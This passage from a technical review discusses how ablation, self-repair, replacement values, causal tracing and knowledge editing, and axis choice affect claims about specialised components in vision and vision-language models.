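They then removed the units one at a time. In a network that classifies handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was 0.095. In a network trained on CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so the more selective units tended to matter less. Nearly all of that negative correlation came from the early layers, and in the later layers selectivity and damage were unrelated.

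Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that overall accuracy hides what selective units do. In a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of place, they removed a unit that responds to beds. Overall accuracy fell only slightly, from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 points and on bedrooms by 15. A loss of 23 points in one class lowers the average over 365 classes by just 0.06 points.

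With 365 classes, some class will always look badly damaged by chance, so Zhou and colleagues also removed random directions, each a mixture of many units. Removing a random direction did less damage to the class it affected most. The two studies are therefore compatible. Likewise, removing a neuron that a vision-language model needs only for reading signs could have almost no effect on the model's average score across image benchmarks.

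Removing units from a trained network can't show whether the network needed selective units in the first place. In *Selectivity considered harmful*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) instead added a penalty on selectivity to the training loss. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, they reduced average selectivity by a factor of 2.5 without lowering accuracy, and by a factor of about 20 with a drop in accuracy of about 2%. They also checked that the selectivity had not moved from single units to combinations of units. However, *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes an experiment in which removing many units together suggested that selectivity is mildly beneficial.

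All these networks were image classifiers, and the selectivity measured was for classes. In the closest result for a vision-language model, Ge and colleagues found that vision-exclusive experts mattered no more than random ones. Training such a model with a penalty on modality selectivity would test whether it needs separate image and text components.

### When later layers compensate

Removal can also make an important component look unimportant. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter language model as it completed factual statements. They replaced the output of one attention layer at a time with its output from other prompts. In their examples, a later attention layer then contributed more to the answer. Some late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the leading answer's logit, lowered it less. For the middle layers, these changes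 made up for about 70% of the replaced layer's contribution to the logit. At that rate, removing a layer that adds 2 to the logit would lower it by only 0.6.

This is known as self-repair. Earlier work suggested that it comes from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off units, but McGrath and colleagues found it in a model trained without dropout.

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) found self-repair after removing single attention heads in models of several families and sizes. They compare a head's direct effect, which is what the head itself adds to the logit of the correct word, with its total effect, which is how far that logit changes when they remove the head. If a head's direct effect is 0.5 but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has compensated for the other 0.3.

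When a head was removed, the amount by which the rest of the model compensated varied greatly from word to word and sometimes exceeded the head's original contribution. Researchers therefore can't correct for this compensation with a fixed factor. They can report a component's direct effect alongside the effect of removing it, and remove it together with the components likely to compensate for it.

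Both studies used text-only models, but Qwen3-VL-4B compensated in a similar way when Salazar and colleagues blocked its usual route for recognising objects. If a model compensates better for losing image components than for losing text components, a double dissociation will understate how specialised the image group is.

### Replacement values outside the normal range

Rushing and Nanda attribute perhaps 30% of the repair to a step that contains no substitute component. Before the model calculates its logits, it divides the final vector by a number S that is proportional to the vector's length. Removing a head usually shortens the vector, so S falls to a smaller value S′ and everything that remains counts for more. If no other component responds, the change in the correct word's logit is

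change = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

Suppose the logit is 10, the head contributes 0.1 of it, and removing the head makes S/S′ equal to 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.02 × 10 − 1.02 × 0.1, or about +0.1, so it rises even though the head's contribution was positive.

Rushing and Nanda observed such increases in a small language model when they set a head's output to zero. For another head in that model, they looked at the 2% of words to which it contributed most. S fell in every case when they replaced the head's output with zeros, in 98.75% of cases when they used its average output, and in 90.66% when they used its output from other text. Zero was therefore the most disruptive of the three replacements here, because it always shortened the vector.

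Setting a unit to zero sometimes does less damage than setting it to its average. Morcos and colleagues found this in convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10. The units in those networks can't be negative. If they are often exactly zero, the later layers received zeros regularly during training but may not have received a constant average.

Huang and colleagues set selected neurons in a vision-language model to zero, to −0.1 or to the layer's lowest activation, and found that the choice strongly affected performance. Setting randomly chosen neurons to negative values did no harm, which suggests that the selected neurons do matter. But the size of the drop in performance depends partly on the replacement value, so a result is more convincing if it holds both for zeros and for activations from a matched input.

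### Finding a component and editing it

Researchers often check that they have found where a model stores something by changing that part of the model and observing the output. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether successful editing depends on the location, using 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter language model, completes correctly.

Causal tracing is a method for locating a fact in a model. It adds noise to the subject of a sentence, such as "Space Needle", then restores the original activations in a few neighbouring layers. The tracing effect is the share of the lost probability that returns. In one example, the probability of "Seattle" is 0.923 normally and 0.001 with noise. If restoring some layers raised it to 0.5, the effect would be (0.5 − 0.001) / (0.923 − 0.001), or 54%.

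They then used ROME, an editing method, to change the weights of one feed-forward layer so that the model would give a false answer. At layer 6, the usual place for these edits, the correlation between tracing effect and editing success was −0.13, and in most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

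One plausible reason is that an edit can work without replacing the stored fact. A layer that plays no part in recalling Seattle can still write a new city into the running vector, and later layers may then use it. Successfully editing a layer is therefore weak evidence that the model normally uses that layer to recall the fact. Tracing a fact to a layer also doesn't show that the layer is the best one to edit.

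Later work suggests that how well tracing predicts editing success depends on the model. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compared the two across the layers of two models that don't generate text strictly from left to right. The rank correlation was 0.98 in LLaDA but 0.33 in Dream, where edits worked well over a much wider range of layers. These correlations are between layers, using averages over many facts. Hase and colleagues compared individual facts within a layer, so the high correlation in LLaDA doesn't contradict their result.

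Some methods for vision-language models still rely on localisation. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) estimates how much each feed-forward layer contributes to a fact and edits the highest-scoring layers. Justifying that choice would require comparing those layers with others for the same facts.

The connector between the image encoder and the language model is a useful test case because only image information passes through it. In *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), editing the connector left text-only answers intact, as expected, but disturbed answers about other images more than any other method did. The test was hard because those images were similar to the edited one. Even so, a component can carry only image information and still be a poor place to change a single fact about an image.

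### When the axes are arbitrary

A specialised unit can also disappear when one describes the same model with different axes. In CLIP's shared space, rotating all image and text embeddings in the same way leaves every similarity unchanged. Take a two-dimensional example in which one pair has these values:

| | Image embedding | Text embedding | Image's share in each dimension | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
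| Original axes | (0.8, 0.6) | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.57, 0.43 | 0.96 |
| Rotated by 45° | (0.14, 0.99) | (−0.14, 0.99) | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.96 |

On the original axes, one dimension leans towards images and one towards text. After the rotation, neither leans either way, although the model matches images with captions exactly as before. The real axes may not be entirely arbitrary, because *Two Effects, One Trigger* found the modality gap concentrated in a few dimensions, and arbitrary axes would probably spread it over many. Still, a label for one embedding dimension depends on the axes as well as on the model.

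Neurons are more plausibly natural units, because the model applies a non-linear function to each one separately. If this function replaces negative numbers with zero, two neurons with inputs 1 and −1 will output 1 and 0. Rotating the inputs by 45°, applying the function and rotating back gives 1 and −1 instead. The rotation changes what the network computes, so the original axes matter. Whole attention heads and experts are similarly natural units, because each has its own attention weights or routing score.

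This argument doesn't guarantee that single neurons carry single functions. Zhou and colleagues tested this by comparing single units with random directions. To remove a random direction, they rotated a layer's activations, set one coordinate to zero and rotated back. Removing real units did more damage to particular classes than removing random directions, so single units were a reasonable choice in the two networks tested. The result also depends on training, because a network trained with dropout in that layer spread the information about each class over many more units. Running the same comparison on the neurons that MINER selects would show whether they are more specialised than mixtures of them.

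Another option is to study a direction without assuming it follows an axis. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) subtracts the average image representation from the average text representation and scales the result to length one. If the space rotates, this direction rotates with it. The study covers Chameleon-7B and Qwen3-VL, and tests whether the effects of its interventions are specific to the task, the direction and the layer. Directions from two halves of the data agreed almost perfectly (0.9992 or higher). Replacing artificial images with COCO photographs barely changed the directions and reproduced the study's dissociations. The agreement between halves shows that the direction is easy to estimate, but a constant offset between images and text would be too, so the interventions are better evidence that the direction has a function.

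### Do components keep their roles in other data and other models?

Most measurements of dual encoders were made on CLIP and its relatives. Most measurements of decoder models were made on open models with 2 to 13 billion parameters, especially versions of LLaVA and Qwen-VL. InternVL2-76B and Qwen3-VL-32B are among the few larger models measured. Outsiders can't record the activations of leading commercial models, so it is unknown whether the results apply to them.

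The best evidence that components keep their roles comes from changing the dataset. Hua and colleagues' promotion heads had the same effects on accuracy and on the model's internal vectors across all five of their datasets. Amplifying the image promotion head made the vectors cluster more by image label and less by caption, and amplifying the caption promotion head did the opposite. Lietzow and colleagues found most of their promoting heads again on a second dataset. Such stability is not guaranteed, since adding captions to the video questions greatly changed MINER's selection.

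Researchers can compare only kinds of component across models of different sizes, because an individual head, such as head 14 in layer 11, has no counterpart in another model. Gandikota and Bau's gaze heads and Salazar and colleagues' routes from image to answer both appear in Qwen3-VL models of several sizes, though the best number of gaze heads to steer varies widely.

The relationship between what a unit responds to and its role can hold across networks, even when units in the same position do different jobs. Zhou and colleagues trained a classifier on units from three networks to predict, from what a unit responds to, which class removing the unit would harm most. On two other networks, which had started from different random weights, the classifier was right for 38–39% of units, far above chance with 365 classes.

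The closest evidence on training stages is the overlap that Cui and colleagues found between the neurons of vision-language models and those of related text-only models. But the model may need those neurons to give any usable answer, so the overlap is weak evidence about whether image or text components survive further training. A researcher could test this directly using copies of one model saved at different points in its training. They would select image and text groups in an early copy, remove the same groups from each later copy, and check whether the interaction persists.
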